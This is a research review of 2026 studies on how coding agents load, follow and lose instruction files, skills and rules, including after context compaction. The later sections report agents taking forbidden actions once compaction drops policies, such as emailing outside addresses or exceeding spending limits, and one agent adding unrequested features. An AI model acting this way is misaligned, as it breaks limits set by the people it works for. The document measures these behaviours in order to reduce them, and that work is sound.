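*Cortex* has a more detailed comparison of activation modes. Its author, Samuele Giampieri, built a small Python project for orders and invoices with four conventions:

- Record every change that users can see in the changelog.
- Store money as whole cents, and scale amounts only with the project's own functions.
- Add a registry entry, a row in the documentation and a sample of the expected output for each new exporter.
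- Read the current time only through the project's clock module.

Code can break any of these conventions and still work. A fifth group of tasks, ordinary bugs that involved no convention, served as a control.

A script playing the developer gave the agent 26 tasks over 10 rounds and always answered the same kind of mistake with the same correction. When a correction recurred, Giampieri's tool had the model draft a rule or skill to prevent the mistake. The tool then ran the agent on saved tasks with and without the new text. It kept the text only if the text improved results overall, didn't make them noticeably worse on any single task, and had entered the context at least once.

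Giampieri ran the whole process four times, each time from a fresh copy of the project, and tested the resulting rules and skills on 30 new tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the coding and drafted the rules. The table shows its average pass rate on the new tasks across the four runs.

| Type of task | Passed without rules or skills | Passed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | 0% | 97% |
| Money | 26% | 79% |
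| Exporters | 2% | 52% |
| Time | 55% | 82% |
| Ordinary bugs | 100% | 99% |

Across the four conventions, the pass rate rose from 21.5% to 76.5%, a gain of 55.0 points (95% confidence interval 34.1 to 74.1). Of the 361 attempts that failed without the rules and skills, 341 passed the tests but broke the convention. All four conventions were in the project's CONTRIBUTING.md, but the agent opened that file in only 0.5% of these attempts, which fits the result from Yang and colleagues.

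Over the four runs, the tool kept 16 rules and two skills, all with `paths`. These counts slightly overstate the advantage of rules, because most of the drafts were rules. The tool also rejected any skill that the model never opened, however good its advice.

### The same advice, delivered in different ways

In one of the four runs, Giampieri also varied how the advice reached the model. Every version included the same 559-character CLAUDE.md.

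| What the agent had | Characters in every request | Convention tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules or skills | 559 | 20.8% |
| Three rules and one skill, all with `paths` | 559 | 87.5% |
| The same texts without `paths` | 1,688 | 75.0% |
| The contribution guide, added to CLAUDE.md | 2,519 | 76.4% |
| One rule and three skills, written by hand | 728 | 48.6% |

The agent rarely opened the contribution guide when it was a separate file. Adding the guide to CLAUDE.md raised the pass rate from 20.8% to 76.4%. The guide adds about 490 tokens to each request, assuming four characters per token. Always-on loading seems reasonable for a guide this short.

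The rules and skill with `paths` scored 11.1 points higher than the guide, but the confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 22.5. Giampieri tested the guide in a later batch, in which the agent without rules or skills scored 4.2 points lower than it had earlier, so part of the gap may come from the change of batch.

File triggers do not seem to have made the rules more effective, even though removing `paths` lowered the overall pass rate from 87.5% to 75.0%. The whole drop came from the exporter tasks, where the advice was in the skill. Without `paths`, the three rules became always-on, and the agent passed all 54 attempts at changelog, money and time tasks. With `paths`, the reported rates work out to 84 of 90 attempts (93%).

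Without `paths`, Claude Code listed the exporter skill's description from the start of the session, and the model didn't open the skill in any of the 18 attempts at exporter tasks. Giampieri also tested a version that kept `paths` and the description but replaced the skill's body with filler, and the model opened it in 16 of 18 attempts. The filler shouldn't have affected that choice, because the model sees only the description when it decides whether to open a skill. The same description therefore almost always led the model to open the skill when it appeared after the agent had worked with a matching file, but never when it was listed from the start.

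One likely reason is that a description is easier to connect with the task when it appears just after the agent has opened an exporter file than when it appears in a list at the start of the session. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

The hand-written version supports the same conclusion. Its changelog and time skills had no `paths`, and the model opened neither in 90 attempts. It passed 0% of the changelog tasks and 56% of the time tasks, almost exactly the same as with no rules or skills.

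*Cortex* also reports that, across the skills Giampieri tested as candidates, the model opened those with `paths` in 28 of the 66 attempts in which Claude Code listed them, and those without `paths` in 0 of 198. By the paper's counts, 160 of the 198 attempts involved decoy skills, which a model should leave closed because they were irrelevant. They gave advice unrelated to the conventions, such as which Python library to use for file paths. The exporter, changelog and time skills are better evidence because they were relevant to the tasks and the model still didn't open them.

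Haiku sometimes opened a skill without `paths`. In a separate test, Claude Code listed some of the decoys 1,263 times, and the model opened them 46 times (about 4%).

*Cortex* also cites a study by Khatri (2026) that compared always-on guidance with topic files that the agent retrieved on demand. The study used Claude Code and Codex on real repositories and found no measurable difference in correctness. This is compatible with Giampieri's result, because Giampieri's tasks failed if the agent broke a convention, while a project's ordinary tests would accept working code that breaks one by storing money as decimals.

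### When the pattern is too narrow

File-triggered rules can fail to load if their patterns don't match the files the agent uses. In three of Giampieri's four runs, the money rule covered the whole shop/billing folder and loaded in at least 28 of 30 attempts at new money tasks. In the fourth, the money rules named five individual files and loaded in none of the 30 attempts. The pass rate in that run was 26.7% with or without them.

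That run had started with a rule for the whole folder, which had improved the results. But the tool couldn't determine what had been in the context during seven of the attempts, so it returned no verdict. The model running the tool then discarded the rule and wrote a narrower one.

The narrower rule passed its test because the saved tasks involved the files it named. Testing a pattern on the tasks it was based on can't show whether it is too narrow for other work. A developer who writes the cents rule after fixing a refund could easily make the same mistake by limiting the rule to refund.ts.

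By contrast, rules with broad patterns covering the whole shop folder loaded in 93% to 100% of attempts, even when the task was unrelated. They behaved almost like always-on rules, except that they loaded only after the agent had read a file.

Anthropic's documentation leaves open whether naming a matching file with @ in the request loads a path-scoped rule. Giampieri found that it did in version 2.1.276 of Claude Code. Users of that version could therefore load the cents rule before the agent started work by typing @src/payments/refund.ts.

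### What changes with a stronger model

Giampieri repeated the test from one run with Claude Sonnet 5. The model passed 88.9% of the convention tasks without any rules or skills and 94.4% with those the tool had written for Haiku, a gain of 5.6 points (confidence interval −2.8 to 13.9). The same rules and skills had raised Haiku's pass rate by 66.7 points. Sonnet 5 may have inferred most of the conventions from the existing code, in which case a missing rule would have done little harm.

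In 67 of the 168 attempts that were supposed to run without the rules and skills, Sonnet 5 still saw the text of at least one rule or skill because Git had copies of the removed files. Those attempts didn't succeed more often than the rest of the 168, so seeing the text probably doesn't explain the high baseline.

The experiment has other limits. Giampieri worked alone, and nobody has replicated the results. He designed the project so that Haiku would break its conventions, and revised tasks that the model solved without help. The tool learned nothing when he ran it on structlog, a real open-source project, where the agent passed the tests and style checks at the first attempt in seven of eight sessions.

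A gain of the same size therefore shouldn't be expected elsewhere. The difference between loaded rules and skills the model must choose is more likely to hold, but it needs testing on other models.

### Whether the model or the harness makes the difference

Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested skills across several models and harnesses in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The researchers collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in these programs and made them all available during 40 audits with 120 known vulnerabilities. The agents saw each skill's name and description but were not told to use any of them. The researchers counted a skill as opened only if the agent read its full text.

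| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent opened a skill | Vulnerabilities found without skills | Vulnerabilities found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
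| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines whether an agent opens skills and that the harness has little influence. Their claim about the model is well supported, because with the same harness and skills, GPT-5.5 opened a skill in every audit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never did.

The second half is much weaker. It rests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which opened almost no skills in any of the three harnesses, so its results can't show whether the harnesses differ. Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to open a skill, which is hard to attribute to weak ability because it found more vulnerabilities without skills than any model except GPT-5.5. Opus ran only in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 only in Codex, so the gap between them could come from the models, the way each harness presents its skills, or both.

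Every skill and task in this study was about auditing, so the lack of use is harder to excuse than with Giampieri's decoys. Other experiments found much higher rates. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, for example, two models opened the skill in nearly nine out of ten runs. Opening rates differ so much between setups that a single average for agent-requested instructions would mean very little.

Small gains in the detection results also call for caution. Opus found two more vulnerabilities with skills available even though it opened none, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, found three fewer, also without opening any. Differences of this size can evidently arise without any skill text in the context. The gain for GPT-5.5 is more convincing because the researchers ran that comparison three times, and the agent found between 16 and 22 more vulnerabilities each time. They ran the other combinations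 only once.

Skills may also affect an agent that never opens them. In statistical tests, Opus in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex behaved differently when skills were available. The 83 skill descriptions in the context are a plausible cause, although one or two positive results among so many tests could be due to chance.

When an agent opens a skill also matters. GPT-5.5 usually did so before inspecting the code closely, while GLM-5.1 did so only after exploring much of it, when a skill that sets out the order of an audit is less useful.

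### Longer lists of skills

An agent can also open the wrong skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with collections that contained one skill made for the task and a varying number of others. The intended skill made up 29.6% of the skills agents used when the collection held 5 skills, and 3.3% when it held 100. Random choice would give 20% and 1%, so the agents did better than chance but were usually wrong.

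When the researchers filled the collection with similar skills, the right one became harder to identify, but the agents completed about as many tasks as before. A related skill can contain much of the same advice. This overlap is more likely to help with general procedures, such as setting up a test environment, than with a specific rule like the cents rule. A skill about formatting currency would be closely related but might not mention how to store amounts.

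*Cortex* summarizes another benchmark, by Ke and colleagues (2026), in which the collection of skills grows over time. By the final stage, agents based on GPT-5 models opened almost none of the available skills. When the researchers offered only the skills made for each task, Codex opened most of them, while Claude Code opened about one in seven. Removing unused skills may therefore help some agents find the right one, but it won't be enough for every agent.

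### A planned test of what makes agents open skills

*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment that should answer several of these questions. The paper starts with tasks that need more than one skill. If an agent independently opens each of four relevant skills 60% of the time, it opens all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). To open all four in 90% of sessions, it would need to open each one about 97% of the time.

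An agent's decisions to open skills are probably not independent. An agent that has opened one skill may be more likely to open the next, and the audit results suggest that some agents either always or never use skills. With the same average of 0.6, complete success would then be more common than 13%, but there would also be more sessions in which the agent opens nothing.

The plan has 20,400 trials. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, will each run in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Each model will run in the other vendor's harness as well as its own, the comparison missing from the auditing study. The tasks come from four areas of software engineering and use the same small web server. In the basic setup, the agent has four skills to choose from, and only one fits the task.

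The researchers will then change one part of the setup at a time. Some of the planned changes correspond closely to choices that developers make:

| What the researchers will vary | Related choice for a developer |
|---|---|
| Detail in the skill's name and description | How to write the description |
| Total number of skills available, from 1 to 140 | How many skills to keep installed |
| Strength of an instruction to use skills | Whether to add an always-on pointer |
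| Wording of the task | How to phrase a request |

The test of instructions is especially useful because Cognition's advice and the suggestion to mention a money skill in CLAUDE.md both rely on such instructions. The researchers will also run the test with no relevant skill available, which should show whether a strong instruction makes agents open skills they don't need.

Skill descriptions also need attention. Lee and colleagues cite research in which 26.4% of a sample of public skills had no description for the model to use. In the same research, the model did not open 64 of 600 tested skills when given their original descriptions.

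Before the main trials, the researchers will check that each skill fits its task. They will revise the task or the skill unless Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code opens the right skill in all 60 attempts. If the true rate were 95%, a perfect score would happen only about 5% of the time, so passing is good evidence of a higher rate. Because the experiment starts from unusually clear matches, it should show what makes a reliable skill less reliable, but not how often agents open the skills that developers typically write.

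The plan covers only skills, so it can't compare them with file-triggered rules. None of the finished or planned experiments uses Cursor or Devin Desktop, which surround a rule's description with different instructions. The results above suggest that those instructions could matter.

A developer can run a small version of the test by giving the agent the same task in fresh sessions and counting how often it opens the rule. If the agent opens it in ten sessions out of ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 74%. Showing that the rate is above 95%, with the same confidence, takes 59 sessions without a miss.

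## Studies of whether loaded instructions are followed

An always-on rule loads without a matching pattern or an opened skill, but the agent can still disregard it. Several 2026 studies measured how often this happens and whether the length and layout of the instruction files affect it.

### A comment that agents never add unprompted

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects. This is the paper Cai and colleagues cite on length and placement. In most sessions, CLAUDE.md included an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program then checked each function for the comment.

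The instruction is trivial to follow. In the sessions without instruction files, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment. When the instruction was near the top of a 250-line CLAUDE.md, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 67.7% of functions.

McMillan varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
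| Position in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two nested CLAUDE.md files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis favored no effect over an effect by a factor of about 10 for length and about 19 for contradiction, though these factors depend on what effect sizes the analysis assumes are plausible. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and does not rule out effects of up to about 6 points.

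The contradiction result is surprising because AGENTS.md told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. The agent may have treated the audit comment as an exception to a general style rule. One pair of instructions isn't enough evidence to dismiss Anthropic's warning that the model may follow either of two conflicting rules.

The task affected compliance much more than the layout did. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building an analytics dashboard, but only 45.1% when restructuring an existing sidebar. Compliance also varied by model, with Sonnet complying in 67.7% of functions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 54.9% when given the same file.

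An agent's assurance that it has understood a rule is also weak evidence that it will follow the rule. The agent mentioned the instruction in about 10% of sessions, and in those sessions it still left the comment out of 28% of functions.

### Whether this tests the advice on file length

Anthropic recommends a limit of 200 lines for CLAUDE.md. McMillan tested files of 100 and 250 lines and found slightly higher compliance with the longer one, which is fairly direct evidence against a sharp drop in compliance just past 200 lines.

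McMillan tracked only one instruction, so the study doesn't show that long files are harmless. A real 500-line file might contain a hundred rules, and the agent could keep following one conspicuous rule while missing more of the others. McMillan also estimates that 250 lines are two or three thousand tokens, so even the 500-line file would fill only about 3% of a 200,000-token window. Files of several thousand lines remain untested.

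Cursor's advice to keep rules under 500 lines is also untested. McMillan's longest file only reached that limit, and all the sessions used Claude Code.

### Compliance as the agent writes more code

Apart from the effects of the instruction's presence and the choice of task, the largest effect McMillan found was a decline in compliance within sessions. The odds of compliance (functions with the comment divided by functions without it) fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, odds of 3 to 1 (75% compliance) would fall to about 1.7 to 1 (63%) after ten more functions.

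The average decline conceals large differences between tasks and file types. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function in the dashboard task and 4.5% in the sidebar task, but showed no overall decline when the agent added a sign-in system. Within the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. Part of the decline could therefore come from the types of file agents tend to write late in a session.

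The agent's omissions began early and were intermittent. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still followed the rule in 55% of the functions after it. Each session consisted of a single request and usually took about 14 turns, so the omissions are unlikely to be due to the rule being lost in summarization.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planned a test of whether rules lose their effect over three-step tasks. Automatic checkers flagged 2.18 more problems per 100 new lines in the third step than in the first (confidence interval −0.08 to 4.96), which Dhuri calls inconclusive. The checkers were also unreliable, since all 31 flags that Dhuri reviewed by hand were false alarms.

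### Instructions in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined instructions that developers had written for their own projects. They linked 621 versions of files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md to 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while each version was current. They then turned the instructions into automatic checks:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and classified 6,552 of them as explicit, actionable and checkable from the files in a commit. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.
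2. For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair obeyed the instruction and the other broke it.
3. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of them. This left 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each accepted script on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commit.

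Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. The average compliance rate of 59.8% is close to McMillan's figures, but McMillan's agent followed one rule some of the time, whereas the agents here seemed to follow most rules either always or never.

Some of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

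Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. When the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If an instruction illustrates a naming convention with a file called `user_service.py`, a faulty script might require that exact name. Such a script would fail nearly every commit, so a good part of the "never followed" group could be measurement error. Other scripts overstated compliance by reporting it whenever they found no violation.

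The high group is also hard to interpret because the study has no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction, so the 54.4% does not measure the share of instructions that changed what the agent did.

Rewriting a rule may help when agents keep breaking it. In 160 cases where developers updated a rule, Cai and colleagues found that the project's compliance with it rose from 49.14% to 72.13% afterwards. The new wording might not explain the whole increase, because a developer who has just revised a rule is likely to fix existing violations and watch for new ones.

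### Task success and cost

Many developers add instruction files hoping the agent will solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using four combinations of agent and model, with agents including Claude Code and Codex. The test included 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files.

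The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds raised the cost of a task by roughly a fifth. File length had no significant effect on the results, which fits McMillan's finding on compliance.

The files affected what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Projects that mention uv are also set up to use it, so the file doesn't explain the whole difference. But agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files than the same agents without one, and this extra work explains much of the cost.

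Project overviews were the least useful content and didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions. The cents rule would qualify, although following it wouldn't raise a success rate measured by ordinary tests.

Studies disagree about whether context files raise costs. According to Voria and colleagues, Lulla and colleagues (2026) found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished 28.6% faster and used 16.6% fewer tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) suggests that the studies conflict because one tested Codex and the other Claude, and the same task can be easy for one agent and hard for the other. This can't be the full explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found higher costs.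 What the files contained may matter more, because an instruction to test every change adds work, while a warning about a slow test suite saves time.

An agent can also follow a rule too readily. Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word rules file with two instructions that clashed on some tasks: do exactly what the task asks, and add idempotency keys, which are identifiers that stop a repeated request from being carried out twice. Codex added the keys even when the tasks hadn't asked for them, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task instead, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri wrote the tests to favour the task over the rule, so the drop partly reflects that choice. Still, a rule like this in an always-on file could lead an agent to add unrequested features in unrelated work.

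### Checks outside the model

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns the text of an instruction file into executable checks, much like hooks that a developer would otherwise write by hand. It first uses the headings to work out where each instruction applies. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. It then generates one of several kinds of check:

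| Kind of instruction | Example | How the tool checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command before it runs |
| Code style | Use arrow functions | Searches the structure of the code |
| Architecture | Keep lower layers independent of higher ones | Examines which files import which |
| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model, which can only issue a warning |

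When a mechanical check fails, the agent receives the rule and the location of the violation, and can correct its work. On 300 tasks, Sharma reports 88.3% compliance when these checks were used and 67.0% when the instructions were only in the prompt, so the checks cut violations by about two thirds. Asking a language model to reflect on the work gave only 50.3% compliance, so this is no substitute for mechanical checks. Sharma also reports that the checks didn't reduce the agents' ability to solve the tasks.

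The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming problems. Gloaguen and colleagues note that none of its projects has a developer-written instruction file. Sharma's instructions must therefore have come from elsewhere, and the gain could differ for the vaguer rules that many teams write.

### What this implies for the choice of mode

None of these studies measures how often agents follow the same rules under all four modes. In McMillan's sessions with nested CLAUDE.md files, for example, the tracked instruction was always in the root file. Khatri's comparison of always-on and on-demand instructions comes closest:

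| Agent | No instructions | Always-on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% of runs passed | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri measured task success, and the experiment's 17 tasks were too few to reliably detect even a 30-point difference. In two of the three projects, the on-demand files also contained 10 to 18 times as much text as the always-on version.

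The third project, a compiler called opshin, had the same text in both versions, including a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session. The always-on version reduced this to 2.44 and the on-demand version to 1.67. On-demand text can evidently work when, as here, a line in the system prompt tells the agent to consult it. With so few tasks, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

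Without better comparisons, a rough estimate of overall compliance is *q* × *c*, where *q* is the share of relevant cases in which a rule loads and *c* is the share of those in which the agent follows it. This assumes the agent never follows the rule without seeing it. For an always-on rule, *q* is 1, so McMillan's figure of 67.7% for *c* is also its overall compliance. With the same *c*, a conditional rule that loads half the time would achieve about 34%. Even if the agent always followed the conditional rule once it loaded, the rule would have to load in more than 67.7% of relevant cases to do better than the always-on rule.

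A conditional mode therefore must either load rules very reliably or make the agent pay more attention to them. File-triggered loading might offset the decline McMillan observed, because it places a rule near the code it concerns. But in *Cortex*, scoped rules did no better than the same rules without `paths`, and nobody has tested late loading in long sessions.

On this evidence, always-on is the better choice for a short convention that the agent wouldn't guess, such as the cents rule, because adding a few lines to a file of ordinary length doesn't seem to weaken the other instructions much. A stronger reason to make a rule conditional is that it causes extra work. An agent that followed an instruction to run the full payments test suite would waste time during a documentation fix, so that instruction belongs in a rule that loads only with payment files.

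## Measurements of what compaction drops

The estimate *q* × *c* treats a rule that loads once as present for the rest of the session. This can be wrong in a long session, because compaction may remove the rule's text partway through. Several 2026 studies compare the instructions agents received with the summaries that replaced them, and some also test whether the agents then broke the missing rules.

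### Instructions that users typed in real sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 Claude Code sessions, each with at least one compaction, from SWE-chat, a dataset of real coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had typed before the compaction and that still applied. In a separate step, the model read only the next summary and judged whether an agent relying on that summary would still know each instruction. An instruction counted as known if the summary paraphrased it.

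The summaries kept 81% of the instructions, but the loss was very uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Warn the user under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch a certain part of the code | 36.8% |

The summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Leave the refund code alone today" belongs in the last row. If each compaction kept 63% of such instructions, about a quarter would survive three compactions (0.63³ ≈ 0.25). The true share is probably higher, because an instruction prominent enough to survive one summary is more likely to survive the next.

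A second judge, from a different model family, was stricter and measured an overall loss of 24.5% instead of 19%. It also measured the lowest loss for descriptions of what to build. The dataset contains only 39 instructions about how to work, so the six-fold difference is approximate.

These figures cover only the summaries, not the rest of the context. If a user typed a rule that was also in CLAUDE.md, the judge could count it as dropped even though Claude Code re-read the file right after compaction.

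### Three rules that the task stated once

Salle and colleagues also ran agents in OpenCode on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The agent can run the original but can't read its code. Only the first message gives the three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation that doesn't wrap the old program.

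Although the summary prompt called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, the model writing the next summary no longer has the rule's text.

| Model | Rules missing from each summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
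| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models omitted more rules than Opus, and they probably wrote most of the late summaries because they compacted several times as often at the lowest threshold. The differences between models are easier to interpret, and they suggest the choice of model can matter more than asking it to keep constraints.

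Codex's compaction prompt similarly lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), version 2.1.312 of Claude Code contains eight compaction prompts, and a remote setting selects which one to use. Two developers with the same version could therefore get summaries written to different instructions.

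### Why prohibitions are harder to recover

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can continue without knowing that the refund code is off limits, but it may then do the task wrongly.

They also point out that an agent can recover a deliverable's requirements from the deliverable's files. If a user asks for an export button and the summary omits the request, the half-finished button is still in the code. A prohibition usually leaves no such trace, because refund.ts looks the same whether the user forbade changes to it or never mentioned it.

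The second point explains why a lost prohibition is hard to repair, but not why summaries omit prohibitions more often. Code on disk couldn't have raised the score for descriptions of what to build, because the judge saw only the summaries. That leaves the first explanation for the difference, and nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Agents can recover information from files, which helps explain why benchmarks rarely reveal that compaction has dropped rules. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Their goal was fixed and their progress was saved on disk. A score for the finished program also doesn't measure whether the agent retained the rules.

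The evidence in this study that missing rules led to violations is weak. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule 0.6% of the time when the summary had omitted it and 0.3% of the time when the summary had kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Either difference could be due to chance. Of the 12 Opus runs that broke a ProgramBench rule, 10 did so before any compaction.

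### A much lower estimate

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17% of constraints survived compaction on average. The tests usually placed one constraint in the first user message, followed by about 100,000 tokens of chat, tool use or research. In another test, which used 126 constraints from real GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, no compaction method kept more than 28.6%.

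Most of the methods used open-weight models, and two discarded text without writing a summary. This probably explains much of the gap between their results and the 81% in SWE-chat. The position of instructions may explain some of the rest. Users in real sessions can give an instruction at any point, and in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, a constraint near the end of the conversation survived more often than one at the start.

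Emphasizing a constraint with "This is an important constraint:" also raised retention by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's compaction prompt and from 24% to 38% with Pi's. Repeating a constraint helped too, up to a point. A developer could therefore restate the day's restrictions before running `/compact`, though these retention rates are too low to rely on.

Constraints on how the model should work had the lowest retention of the five types that Wang and colleagues tested. The SWE-chat summaries also omitted such instructions far more often than average. The two studies used different models and definitions, so their agreement is more persuasive than either set of percentages.

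### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether losing rules changes an agent's behaviour, using sessions that end with a request to break a rule. In one, a policy forbids sending email outside the company. The agent does some ordinary work, and then the user asks it to email an outside address. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

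There were nine such tasks. Five involved rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, and four involved general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Chen ran each task three times per model and condition:

| Model | Violations with no policy | With the policy in full | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
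| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 50% in the organization-specific tasks, but only to 6% for the safety norms. Models often refuse to reveal a customer's social security number even when no policy forbids it, but a $100 spending limit affects their behavior only while it is in the context. Most rules in coding projects are organization-specific, like the spending limit.

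Chen then tested whether the missing text caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a policy that was present in an uncompressed conversation. When it received a summary without the policy, it broke the policy 60% of the time. The rate returned to 0% when Chen put the policy back into the same summary.

The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. In a test of three models on the organization-specific tasks, agents broke the policy in 7% to 13% of sessions when they worked from GLM's summaries, and in 33% to 93% when they worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. GLM itself broke the policy in 53% of sessions when it worked from a DeepSeek summary, so its perfect score in the table is due more to the summaries it writes than to how it acts on them.

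The 30% overall rate is not a reliable estimate for coding agents, because every session ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas half of the dropped instructions in SWE-chat never became relevant again. Chen also kept the summaries very short. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Even 300 words is short compared with the 1,725-token summary in Anthropic's simulation of Claude Code.

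### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, has the harness store the policy separately and add its exact text after every compaction. Pinning used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned policy and 90% with the policy in the ordinary conversation.

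Pinning is a form of re-injection, so this is the closest available test of what Claude Code does with the root CLAUDE.md. Chen also varied where the policy was when compaction happened, using three models and the organization-specific tasks:

| Where the policy was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |
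| Memory entry | 45 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |

To pin a rule, the harness must identify it, which is easy for a rule file but harder for a sentence typed in chat. Wang and colleagues addressed this with a small model that reads each user message, copies any constraints into a list, and leaves the list out of summarization. The list kept over 90% of constraints in all three settings. Compliance on a two-choice test rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%. This approach would suit an instruction like "leave the refund code alone today", although the harness would also need a way to remove the restriction tomorrow.

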